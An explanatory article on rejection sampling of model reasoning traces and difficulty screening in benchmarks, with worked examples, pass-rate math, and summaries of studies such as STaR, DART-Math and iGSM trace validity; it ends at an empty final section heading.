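# Rejection sampling of reasoning traces and difficulty filtering in benchmarks for frontier AI models

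## The two filters behind a hard benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which researchers use to compare AI models and track progress over time. For large language models, the programs behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks are often exam-style questions. Benchmarks for frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time) have to be hard, because researchers can't rank the models if they all answer nearly every question correctly.

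Many builders of hard benchmarks run existing models on their candidate questions before release, and they can use the results in two ways. Rejection sampling means drawing many attempts at one question and keeping only those that pass a check, usually that the final answer is right. A difficulty screen keeps or drops whole questions according to how models did on them, and in practice builders keep the questions that models get wrong. Both filters are often applied to the same batch of attempts.

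### What a benchmark item contains

*Humanity's Last Exam* is the best-known benchmark to use a difficulty screen. To build it, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) asked each contributor for a question, its correct answer and a detailed rationale explaining the solution. The correct answer is the answer key, which is used to grade a model's final answer. 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest call for a short exact answer. The rationale, or worked solution, plays no part in scoring, but a reviewer who doubts the answer key can consult it.

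An item also needs a grader, a procedure that compares the model's answer with the key. A program that compares strings of text would mark 0.5 wrong where the key has 1/2, so Phan and colleagues used another language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, as the grader. They instructed the models under test to write out their reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before giving a final answer.

The rest of the explanation uses an invented question, "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5?" The answer key is 15. The worked solution counts by first digit: five numbers begin with 1 (104, 113, 122, 131 and 140), four with 2, three with 3, two with 4 and one with 5. Any current frontier model would solve this easily, so the eight attempts below come from an imaginary weaker model.

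| Attempt | What the trace does | Final answer | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counts all triples of digits that sum to 5, including those starting with 0 | 21 | 0 |
| 2 | Counts by first digit: 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | Same slip as attempt 1 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | Lists the numbers but misses 500 | 14 | 0 |
| 5 | Counts 21 triples, then subtracts the 6 that start with 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 6 | Same slip as attempt 1 | 21 | 0 |
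| 7 | Multiplies the five possible first digits by three, for no good reason | 15 | 1 |
| 8 | Same slip as attempt 1 | 21 | 0 |

### Pass rates, and why attempts differ

The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a question that the grader marks correct. If $g_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ is correct and 0 when it is not, then over $k$ attempts

$$\hat{p} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_k}{k}$$

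which comes to 3/8, or 37.5%, in the table.

The same model can give three different answers to the same question because its output is partly random. A language model writes text in small units called tokens. For each one, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can determine where the rest of the trace leads. In the toy question, a trace that begins by letting all three digits range from 0 upward will probably reach 21, while one that begins by fixing the first digit will probably reach 15. Developers can reduce the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but small rounding differences between runs can still change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

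With eight attempts, the observed pass rate is therefore only a rough estimate of the model's long-run rate. Suppose the long-run rate on the question is 25% and the attempts are independent. The chance of no successes in eight is $0.75^8$, about 10%, and the chance of three or more is about 32%, so the same question could look impossible in one set of eight attempts and fairly easy in another.

Multiple-choice questions also add noise from guessing. A model that picks randomly among five options has an 83% chance of choosing the right one at least once in eight attempts ($1 - 0.8^8$). Phan and colleagues found this noise in their own benchmark. They tried to remove every question that existing models could answer, but the models still scored above zero on the remaining questions, which the researchers attributed to "inherent noise in model inference".

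### Saturation

Builders screen questions because benchmarks saturate, meaning that the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Phan and colleagues said they wrote a new exam because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic subjects. There is a clearer example in *Results*, the public score table of ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests. Ten of the entries dated between June and November 2026 have exactly the same score, 98.5%, on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, those ten range from 89.2% to 95.8%.

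ARC-AGI-1 took years to reach that state. It appeared in 2019, the winner of the first public contest in 2020 solved about 20% of the private test, and the best contest score in 2024 was 53.5%. ARC-AGI-3 went much faster. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. Human testers could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1% at launch in March 2026.

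Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The two setups differ in their harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The earlier GPT-6 Astra had shown a similar gap in September, with best scores of 99.9% on the adapted setup and 62.7% on the standard one.

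The rise from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard harness took about eight months. This is the fairer measure of speed, because the standard harness exists to make models comparable. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated also depends on the harness. With adapted harnesses, the leading models have similar scores near the top. On the standard harness, Faisal reports 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 49.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon, so the benchmark can still rank them. The foundation is working on ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027.

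A pass rate depends on both the model and its setup. Screening these games with GPT-6 Astra on the standard harness would have kept many that the same model solves on the adapted one. The foundation calibrated difficulty on human testers rather than choosing games that frontier models failed. The closest it came to a difficulty screen was requiring that a run of up to a million random moves beat no level after the first.

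Designing and testing games by hand in this way takes a studio of developers. A difficulty screen addresses saturation with less work. The builder gathers a question pool (all the candidate questions before any removal), runs a few screening models on it (the models whose successes and failures determine which questions stay) and releases the questions that remain. The screening models then score near zero on the new benchmark more or less by construction, whatever the questions are like.

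### Both filters on one question

In the toy question, rejection sampling keeps attempts 2, 5 and 7, the accepted traces, and discards the other five. The check here is an outcome check, which tests only the final answer, so attempt 7 passes even though its reasoning makes no sense. A step check, which tests the individual steps, should catch the bad reasoning. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction, sorting methods of evaluating a model's solution by whether they judge the final outcome or the reasoning process.

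A difficulty screen takes the same eight grades and adds them up. Suppose the builder's rule is to keep a question only if the model succeeds at most once in eight attempts. The toy question has three successes, so it goes. In symbols, with a threshold $t$:

- rejection sampling keeps every trace $i$ with $g_i = 1$;
- the difficulty screen keeps the question if $g_1 + \dots + g_8 \le t$.

Here $t = 1$. A stricter builder would set $t = 0$ and keep only questions with no successes. Those questions have no accepted traces from these attempts, so a builder who wants a hard benchmark with model-written, checked solutions has to get the solutions from somewhere else. Setting $t = 1$ is only slightly better, because each surviving question has at most one accepted trace, which may be a lucky guess.

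Both rules use only the grades, and every grade comes from the same answer key and grader. Suppose a typist swaps the digits of the key and enters 51. No attempt matches, so all eight grades are 0. Rejection sampling returns nothing, and the screen keeps an easy question as one of the hardest in the pool. Suppose instead that the person who wrote the question made the common slip and entered 21. Rejection sampling then accepts the four traces with that slip and discards the sound solutions in attempts 2 and 5, and the pass rate rises to 50%.

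The grader can cause similar errors even when the key is correct. If attempt 5 ends with the word "fifteen" and the grader compares answers character by character, the successes fall from three to two, which would keep the question in the benchmark under a threshold of two. A wrong key causes errors in both filters, so running both does not independently check the key.

Developers use the same methods to make training data. Ke and colleagues note that step-by-step solutions written by people are prohibitively expensive to collect, so researchers have begun generating them automatically. They add that techniques for sampling several candidate solutions and selecting among them can also be used to collect traces for training. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a full loop in which developers ask a model to invent new tasks of a given type and solve them, verify the solutions, train on the resulting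 traces, and repeat, possibly for millions of tasks. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether intentionally or not. One piece of its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of bare numbers and no mention of the benchmark, used the benchmark's number-to-color code in its reasoning. This is suggestive, but it is more direct evidence of familiarity with the format than of a training loop.

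Discarding a training question matters little, because the developer can generate another. In evaluation, however, the choice of which questions to discard determines what the published score means, and noise, wrong answer keys and skewed selection become problems.

### Two meanings of "rejection sampling"

The name is older than language models. In statistics, rejection sampling is a way to draw from a distribution that is awkward to sample directly, using one that is easy. John von Neumann described it in 1951. Call the distribution one wants the target, $f$, and the easy one the proposal, $q$. The method needs a constant $M$ large enough that $f(x) \le M q(x)$ for every $x$. It then goes as follows:

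1. Draw a value $x$ from the proposal $q$.
2. Accept it with probability $f(x) / (M q(x))$, and otherwise throw it away.
3. Repeat until there are enough accepted values.

The accepted values follow the target exactly. Suppose the target is a loaded die that rolls a six half the time and each other face one time in ten, and the proposal is a fair die. The largest ratio of target to proposal is $(1/2)/(1/6) = 3$, so $M = 3$. Rejection sampling then accepts every six and accepts any other face with probability $(1/10)/(3 \times 1/6) = 0.2$. On average, it accepts one roll in three ($1/6 + 5/6 \times 0.2 = 1/3$), and half of the accepted rolls are sixes, as in the target.

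In machine learning the name usually means something plainer: draw many traces, keep the ones that pass the check. There is no explicit target and no acceptance probability between 0 and 1. The simplest version is still a special case of the classical method. Let $q(y)$ be the probability that the model writes trace $y$ for a given question, let $g(y)$ be its grade, and let $p$ be the model's long-run pass rate on that question, assumed to be above zero. Keeping every trace that passes amounts to sampling from

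$$f(y) = \frac{q(y)\, g(y)}{p}$$

with $M = 1/p$. The acceptance probability $f(y)/(M q(y))$ then reduces to $g(y)$, which is 1 for a trace that passes and 0 for one that fails. So the accepted traces are exact draws from *something*, namely the model's own habits of writing, restricted to the cases where the grader was satisfied.

A builder who collects accepted traces generally wants sound solutions, but the formula has no term for soundness. If the imaginary model uses the senseless multiplication from attempt 7 in a third of the traces that end in 15, then a third of the accepted traces will contain it too, however many the builder draws.

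Some developers also depart further from the classical method by keeping only a few accepted traces per question, removing near-duplicates, or preferring short traces. Others use the name "rejection sampling" for drawing several answers and keeping the one a scoring model rates highest. Each of these practices changes the distribution of the remaining samples, usually without anyone stating the new target distribution. The classical guarantee of exactness no longer applies, so "rejection sampling" in a benchmark's documentation is best read as describing a procedure whose details still need to be checked.

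## How rejection sampling produces verified solutions

In most published uses, rejection sampling runs through the same steps for every question in the pool:

1. Put the question in a prompt that tells the model to reason step by step and to write its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box.
2. Draw $k$ traces, with enough randomness that they can differ.
3. Extract the final answer from each trace.
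4. Normalize it, so that equivalent forms count as the same answer.
5. Compare it with the answer key and discard the trace if they disagree.
6. Remove duplicates among the remaining traces.
7. Keep the rest as the accepted traces for that question.

A developer who wants training data then fine-tunes a model on the accepted traces. A benchmark builder might instead attach an accepted trace to each question as its worked solution.

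The method took its present form over about three years. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model attempt a set of questions, kept the traces that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the process with the improved model. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) dropped the repetition, drew up to 100 traces per question, and called the method rejection sampling fine-tuning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, then used it as one stage in training its R1 reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) places this stage between two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, such as correct final answers. The stage used about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 other samples, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026).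 Alibaba and Xiaomi have followed similar recipes, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### Extraction, length limits and duplicates

Small choices in these steps can change which traces survive. For example, models don't always put the answer where the prompt asks for it, which makes extraction harder, and answer keys taken from existing solutions have the same problem. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a large math training set from public sources and used a language model to extract a short final answer from each source's solution. They instructed it to prefer the solution's final expression, and otherwise to take the last explicit number or symbolic result. If it found no specific, concise answer, they dropped the question. They had already removed proofs, which are hard to grade automatically, and multiple-choice and true/false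 questions, which a model can guess. These filters limit the pool to questions with short, checkable answers before a model tries to solve any of them.

Length limits also affect pass rates. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) drew 16 traces per question and capped each at 4,096 tokens. A trace that reaches the limit before giving its answer fails, even if its reasoning was sound up to that point. Hard questions tend to need longer traces, so a tight limit probably lowers their pass rates the most.

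Yuan and colleagues show how much the removal of duplicates can matter. They worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and with several sizes of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. Besides checking the final answer, they ran the arithmetic in each trace through Python and discarded traces with calculation errors, which is a limited kind of step check. They then kept one trace for each distinct list of equations. (Two traces with the same equations in a different order counted as distinct.)

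With 100 draws per question, the 7-billion-parameter model produced an average of 53.3 correct traces, but only 5.25 distinct ones. The 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct traces, but only 2.78 distinct ones. A high count of accepted traces is therefore a poor measure of how many different solutions a builder has. The researchers attribute the larger model's repetition to overfitting on the training questions, which made it keep writing nearly the same solution. Fine-tuning on the distinct traces raised the smaller model's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7% but barely changed the larger model's (54.6% before, 54.5% after). Training with the duplicates included gave similar accuracy but took much longer.

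Drawing more samples helps, but with diminishing returns. Doubling the draws from 50 to 100 raised the smaller model's number of distinct traces per question only from 3.94 to 5.25. Pooling traces from several models worked better and brought the smaller model's accuracy to 49.3%.

### How many traces the draws yield

As shown earlier, the accepted traces for a single question follow the model's own distribution, conditioned on passing the check. Across a pool of questions, rejection sampling also reweights the questions, by an amount that can be calculated with basic probability.

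Let $p$ again be the long-run pass rate, and suppose the draws are independent. The chance that the first success comes on draw $n$ is $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, and the average of $n$ under this distribution is

$$\text{expected draws per accepted trace} = \frac{1}{p}$$

With a fixed budget of $k$ draws, the expected number of accepted traces is $kp$. All $k$ draws fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{chance of at least one accepted trace} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

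For example, a model might have pass rates of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.02 on three questions, with 16 traces drawn for each. Deng and colleagues used the same number, as did DeepSeek for each question during reinforcement learning.

| Pass rate | Expected draws per accepted trace | Expected accepted traces in 16 draws | Chance of at least one | Share of all accepted traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 14.4 | over 99.9% | 74% |
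| 0.3 | 3.3 | 4.8 | 99.7% | 25% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.32 | 28% | 2% |

Although the builder drew the same number of traces for each question, the easiest question supplies about three quarters of the accepted traces, and the hardest usually supplies none. The builder would need 149 draws on the hardest question to have a 95% chance of getting at least one accepted trace. In general, if every question gets the same number of draws and the builder keeps all accepted traces, a question's expected share of the set is proportional to its pass rate.

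(Reinforcement learning as DeepSeek ran it has a similar gap. It scores each trace against the average of the group drawn for the same question, so a question on which all 16 traces fail gives the model no information about which reasoning was better.)

Real question pools contain many questions that are very easy or very hard for the model being sampled. Deng and colleagues sampled a 7-billion-parameter math model on DeepMath, a large collection of math questions. The model solved about 40% of the questions in almost every attempt and about 18% in almost none.

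This spread makes coverage lower than the average pass rate would suggest. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems*, Aichberger, Goliński and colleagues (2026) drew eight more traces for each of 6,200 DeepMath questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, had failed on a first deterministic attempt. Based on their figures, about 8% of those traces passed. If every question had a pass rate of exactly 8%, eight draws would produce at least one accepted trace for about 49% of the questions. The actual figure was 35%, because the successes were concentrated on the easier questions. Some shortfall is unavoidable whenever pass rates vary. As $p$ rises, the chance of at least one success grows more slowly, because extra successes on an already covered question add nothing to coverage.

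The skew also appears in published datasets. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DART-Math*, examined part of MetaMathQA, a widely used training set. Its makers had applied rejection sampling to MATH, a collection of competition problems with human difficulty ratings from 1 to 5. Level 5 was the largest group in the original training questions, but in the part examined, 51.1% of level 5 questions had no accepted trace, and level 5 supplied only 10.5% of the traces. The researchers note that the skew is milder on easy sets like GSM8K, where the model can solve most questions.

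For a benchmark builder, this means that accepted traces are most plentiful for the questions a difficulty screen would remove.

### Quotas and extra draws

A builder can correct the skew by fixing the number of accepted traces per question instead of the number of draws. Tong and colleagues tried two versions. In one, they kept drawing until every question had 40 accepted traces. In the other, they set each question's target in proportion to its fail rate, with up to 192 accepted traces for the hardest questions and at least one for the easiest.

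A question with pass rate $p$ needs about $1/p$ draws per accepted trace. To reach 40 accepted traces, a question with a pass rate of 0.9 needs about 44 draws, and one with a pass rate of 0.02 needs about 2,000. Under the proportional rule, the harder question has a target of about 188 traces and needs about 9,400 draws. Some questions would need too many draws to be practical, so the researchers capped the draws per question and kept the traces accepted by then.

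With a cap of 2,048 draws per question, over 90% of questions reached the equal quota, using about 5 million draws in total. The proportional rule needed a cap of at least 8,000 and more than 15 million draws to reach 90%. In the experiments behind the published results, more than 95% of questions reached their targets, which took about 150 million draws, or 160 days on one NVIDIA A100 chip. The last few percent of questions required by far the most draws, and the researchers doubt that such high coverage is necessary.

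The extra draws improved training, at least for weaker models. Tong and colleagues compared their datasets with one of the same size made by ordinary rejection sampling. For Llama3-8B, average accuracy over six math benchmarks rose from 35.2% to 38.7% with equal quotas and to 39.7% with proportional ones. With proportional quotas, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 46.6% on MATH but fell from 81.7% to 81.1% on the easy GSM8K. The average gain was only about one point for Llama3-70B and for a model already specialized in math. The researchers suspect that these stronger models had already learned most of what they could from the questions.

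Another fix, which takes less compute, is to add one accepted trace for each hard question that had none. This didn't noticeably help on MATH. One trace may be enough to provide a worked solution for a benchmark question, but it seems to be too little to teach a model to solve hard problems.

Drawing more traces has a further drawback: each additional draw is another chance to reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

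### Giving the model the answer

Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop stalled once the model stopped solving new questions, because failed questions contributed nothing to the next round of training. They then showed the model the correct answer to each failed question and asked it for reasoning that led there, a step they called "rationalization". If the resulting trace ended in the right answer, they added it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had solved the question unaided.

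In ordinary sampling, the model generates traces from the question alone, while in rationalization it is also given the answer. A trace that is very rare under ordinary sampling can be common under rationalization.

The benefit varied a lot by task. On CommonsenseQA, a five-option multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the hints raised the share of training questions with an accepted trace from about 70% to 87%, and accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hinted traces covered just 0.5% of GSM8K's training questions, so knowing the answer seems to have rarely helped GPT-J, the 6-billion-parameter model used, write a derivation that reached it.

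The researchers also tried raising the temperature, which controls how random the samples are, as an alternative to hints. This made the models worse because more traces reached a correct answer through incorrect reasoning. Yuan and colleagues later saw gains when sampling at a temperature of 0.7, even though that level had hurt performance in the STaR experiments. Their Python check may explain some of the difference, and they also started from models already fine-tuned on worked solutions.

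Hints are riskier for benchmark builders than for developers of training data. If the answer key is wrong, ordinary rejection sampling will often return no traces, which is a warning sign. But a model that has seen the wrong key can write a plausible argument for it, and that argument will pass the outcome check. A hinted trace also can't count toward a pass rate, since the model did not solve the question on its own.

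### Restarting from a failed trace

Aichberger and colleagues use the answer more sparingly. Their method has the acronym DART, though it is unrelated to DART-Math. It starts from a failed trace and tries to change the place where the reasoning might have gone differently:

1. The model writes one trace deterministically, always taking the most likely next token. If it passes, the procedure stops.
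2. If it fails, the model marks where each reasoning step begins and ends.
3. A formula scores each step by how uncertain the model was when writing it, with extra weight on early steps.
4. For the highest-scoring steps, the model sees the original step and the answer key, writes a short note on a different strategy, and then writes a replacement step.
5. The model continues from the replacement to a new final answer, without the key or the note in view.
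6. The usual outcome check decides whether to keep the new trace.

The score for step $j$ is

$$u_j = -\frac{1}{j}\sum_{i} \log P(\text{token } i \text{ of step } j \mid \text{everything before it})$$

A step made of improbable tokens gets a high score. Dividing by $j$ favors early steps, where a change can redirect more of the solution. In a test on questions where only some restarts worked, this ranking put the first successful restart at an average position just under four, compared with nearly seven for random ordering.

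On the 6,200 questions described above, the method found accepted traces for 2,971 (48%), while ordinary sampling with the same number of completed traces found them for 2,168 (35%). Compared with ordinary sampling, the method used an estimated 39% more computation per question attempted, about the same per question recovered, and 30% less per accepted trace. These estimates exclude the computation used to divide the failed trace into steps, which the researchers describe as small.

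A good part of the method's gain over resampling comes from the answer key. On a separate set of 500 problems, resampling the selected steps recovered 148 problems, and the full method recovered 170. Without the key, the method recovered 155 or 158, depending on whether the model wrote the strategy note. Proposing a deliberately different step therefore helps somewhat even without the key, and the key adds another 12 or 15 problems.

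Aichberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the traces from each method. Fine-tuning on traces from their own method gave the highest score in five of six comparisons, ahead of adapted versions of STaR and rejection sampling fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than the coverage figures, because they did one training run per method, chose the best checkpoint using the test questions, and compared training sets of different sizes.

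### Using the wrong attempts

Deng and colleagues keep the sampling unchanged but use the traces it would normally discard. Their method, Trajectory Fusion, creates a single training example by joining one or more wrong attempts to a correct one, with a short fixed prompt between them to mark the change of approach.

The number of wrong attempts depends on the fail rate multiplied by the number of different wrong answers, up to a maximum. In the toy question from the previous section, five of eight attempts fail and give two different wrong answers (21 and 14), so the product is $5/8 \times 2 = 1.25$ before scaling and rounding. If no attempts fail, the method is the same as ordinary rejection sampling.

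With 15,000 training questions, Llama3-8B's average accuracy was 27.9% with ordinary rejection sampling and 34.0% with fusion. With 100,000 questions, the gain from fusion was about three points. Varied errors also helped more than repeated ones. Accuracy on MATH was 43.2% when the wrong attempts had different final answers and 40.7% when they shared the most common wrong answer. The fused examples contain more text than the correct traces alone, so part of the overall gain may come from the extra text.

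Trajectory Fusion does not increase coverage, because each fused example has to end in a correct trace. Deng and colleagues excluded questions for which all 16 attempts failed. The method also has little direct use for a builder who needs clean worked solutions, though the discarded attempts could help a reviewer see how attempts at a question go wrong.

### What checking the answers adds

All these methods assume that checking final answers is worthwhile. Gao and colleagues tested this assumption by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on traces for 100,000 questions, once with verified traces and once with unverified ones.

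| Benchmark | Unverified traces | Verified traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.7% | 91.8% |
| MATH-500 | 90.2% | 92.6% |
| Omni-Math | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 62.2% | 66.0% |
| Average | 75.0% | 77.0% |

Verification raised scores by two points on average and by nearly four on the olympiad problems, but made almost no difference on grade-school problems. The unverified traces came from a strong model and were presumably mostly correct, which would have limited how much checking could add. Gao and colleagues credit verification with ensuring that the reasoning is sound, but their check only tests whether a solution is consistent with the reference answer.

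In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's Alice AI team describes extracting math problems from web documents. Most of the problems had no reference answer, so the team used a majority vote instead. They generated eight solutions to each problem and kept the ones that reached the most common final answer, provided these made up at least half of the eight. This filter improved the trained model, and changing the threshold between 0.375, 0.5 and 0.75 made little difference.

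For some problems, the source document contained an answer, but rejecting solutions that disagreed with it made the trained model worse. Many of the mismatches the team examined came from extraction or parsing errors, such as a missing condition in the problem, so the filter could reject correct solutions.

These results are compatible if the value of verification depends on the quality of the answer key. Gao and colleagues filtered out badly formed questions and took their answers from curated math datasets. The Alice AI team extracted answers from web pages, and these were often less reliable than the answer that several solutions agreed on. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the two teams used different models and data, and the Alice AI report gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

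Majority voting works when a model's correct answers agree and its errors scatter, but it fails when the model repeats the same mistake. In the toy question, four of the eight attempts give 21, three give the correct answer, 15, and one gives 14. A vote with a threshold of one half would accept the four wrong traces and reject all three correct ones. Deng and colleagues found questions of this kind, where the model failed most of the time and nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

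The Alice AI team also found that training on strong models' solutions to easier problems lowered scores on hard math benchmarks. This agrees with the results of Tong and colleagues and is another reason for developers to care about the skew toward easy questions.

### Tracing an existing benchmark

Researchers can also apply rejection sampling to an existing benchmark to find out what kind of reasoning it requires. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, did this with LLMAggreFact, a collection of nine datasets. Each example has a document, a claim, and a label for whether the document supports the claim. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write its reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict for each of 30,400 examples. They kept the 24,100 traces whose verdict matched the label.

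The most common strategy by far in the kept traces was to find a passage that states or contradicts the claim almost directly. Combining information from several places was much less common, although about half the instances in one of the nine datasets needed it. Step-by-step checking was rare, appearing in at most about 0.9% of instances in any dataset. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that high scores on these benchmarks mostly reflect the ability to locate and match text.

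The analysis leaves out the other 21% of examples, about 6,300, and a footnote puts these mismatches outside the paper's scope. This omission is significant because the filter selects on something closely related to the conclusion. The examples a small model gets wrong are likely to include a disproportionate share of those that require several steps or a calculation. If every discarded example needed step-by-step checking, that strategy would account for over a fifth of the benchmark instead of under 1%. The true share is surely much lower than that, but it can't be determined from the kept traces.

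The discarded group probably also contains examples with wrong or debatable labels, where the model's verdict was defensible. Others may have been discarded by chance, because with a single draw per example, a question with a pass rate of 0.7 has a 30% chance of being dropped.

A trace can also be kept because of a lucky guess, since a guess between yes and no is right half the time. If all the mismatches came from coin-flip guesses, about as many guesses would have matched the label, and these would make up roughly a quarter of the kept traces. Rao and Callison-Burch's manual check of 100 traces makes a share that high unlikely.

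Some evidence for this conclusion does not depend on the filter. A specialized 7-billion-parameter verifier that was not trained on these traces performed close to chance on mathematical claims, despite its strong results on the usual benchmarks. This supports the view that those benchmarks test little numerical reasoning, though it doesn't show exactly how much they test.

Drawing 16 traces for each discarded example would be inexpensive, at about 100,000 calls to a small model. Examples that pass on some draws could go back into the analysis with their pass rates recorded. Those that fail every time would be either too hard for the model or mislabeled, and a person would have to read a sample of them to tell which.

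## What a correct final answer proves about the steps

An outcome check accepts every trace that ends in the right answer, whether or not the steps support it. Call a trace sound if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and together they establish the final answer. For one model and one question, let $s$ be the share of attempts that are sound and correct, and $g$ the share that are unsound but match the answer key anyway. Rejection sampling keeps both kinds, so

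$$\text{sound share of accepted traces} = \frac{s}{s+g}$$

In the toy question, attempts 2 and 5 are sound and attempt 7 isn't. That gives $s = 2/8$ and $g = 1/8$, so two thirds of the accepted traces are sound.

The share of accepted traces that are sound depends heavily on how often a guess matches the answer key. Suppose a model solves a question soundly in 10% of attempts and guesses in the other 90%. With five answer options, one guess in five is right, so the fraction of attempts that are correct guesses is $g = 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$, and only $0.10/0.28$, about 36%, of the accepted traces are sound. If the question asks for an exact answer that a guess matches 1% of the time, $g$ falls to 0.009 and the share of sound traces rises to about 92%.

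The 92% figure holds only if the model can solve the question fairly often, as the same calculation shows for other values of $s$.

| Attempts solved soundly | Sound share, five options | Sound share, 1% lucky match |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 99% |
| 10% | 36% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 9% |

An accepted trace is therefore weakest as evidence on the questions that a difficulty screen keeps, even when those questions ask for exact answers.

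Treating unsound traces as pure guesses is a simplification, because many contain real work plus a mistake that cancels out or never affects the answer. Measuring $g$ requires checking the steps themselves, which is difficult when they are written in ordinary language.

### Problems where a program can check every step

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) avoided this difficulty by using iGSM, a generator of synthetic school-math problems. Each sentence of a problem fixes one quantity, either as a number or in terms of other quantities. For example, each manatee has 18 ilea (a part of the gut), and each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, or 21. Each manatee also has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in a marsh. The task is to find the total number of organs in a marsh. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is reduced to its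 remainder after division by 23, a number from 0 to 22.

The generator records which quantities each one depends on, so a program can check a trace against the problem. A trace is valid if it parses and passes four checks:

- it defines every name before using it;
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
- the arithmetic is right;
- it ends by defining the quantity that the question asks for.

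The program separately compares the final answer with the true one. To find the organs per manatee, a trace should add the glands and the ilea. If it adds the number of manatees in the marsh instead of the glands, it fails the second check, even though both numbers are 21 and so the sum is the same.

The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid traces with no unnecessary steps. They then tested the main model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

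| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, 39.7% of all attempts have a valid trace and a correct answer ($s$), and 18.3% have an invalid trace and a correct answer ($g$), so about 68% of the accepted traces would be valid. This share was also 68% in a second training run, although its answer accuracy differed from the first run's by about ten points, and it was 71% in a run twice as long.

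Of the 750 invalid traces, 384 (51.2%) pass all the syntax and arithmetic checks, and their faults appear only when they are compared with the problem. None of the others fails on arithmetic, and nearly all fail to parse, for example because they use a capital letter after defining only the lowercase one.

Many of these faults are mild. In 234 of the 384 traces, a step uses a wrong quantity but gets the right value anyway, as in the manatee example. In 119, a wrong value is later multiplied by zero, and in 24 it cancels out, matches by coincidence or is never used again. So 143 traces, or 6% of the correct answers, clearly contain a wrong value, though some of the unparseable ones may too. Coincidences are also unusually common here because there are only 23 possible values and about 15% of the answers are zero. The 31.6% is therefore a fair measure of invalid derivations in this setting,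 but it probably overestimates how often a correct answer in ordinary mathematics relies on a wrong value.

The checker does not verify which operation combines the quantities. At 23 operations, it passed 109 traces that led to wrong answers.

### Training on swapped and shuffled traces

The researchers also trained a model on problems paired with traces from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, but it answered 82% of the problems within the training range correctly. Most of those problems were short. Accuracy was essentially perfect up to four operations and fell to 20% at fifteen. Beyond the training range it was 16 to 17%, close to what a model would score by always answering 0. A model that answered without writing a trace scored 88% within the training range, so the swapped traces seem to have contributed nothing.

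Training on shuffled traces gave a different result. The researchers shuffled the tokens in the first 10% of sentences and left the rest intact. The trained model wrote a scrambled block followed by well-formed steps, and none of its traces passed the checker. It was still as accurate as the model trained on clean traces, even at 23 operations (60% against 58%). With 30% of the sentences shuffled, accuracy at 15 operations was 75%, compared with 25% for the model with no trace. The traces helped the model even though a reader could not follow their opening sentences. The zero pass rate somewhat exaggerates the damage, because one scrambled block makes the whole trace invalid even if the later steps are good.

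A trace can also lack unnecessary steps because of the data the model was trained on. The model trained on minimal traces included no unnecessary quantities in 99.9% of its traces at 15 operations. When the training traces instead computed every quantity in the problem, the share was 40%. So a builder who prefers short accepted traces is not necessarily selecting for better reasoning.

### What carries over to frontier models

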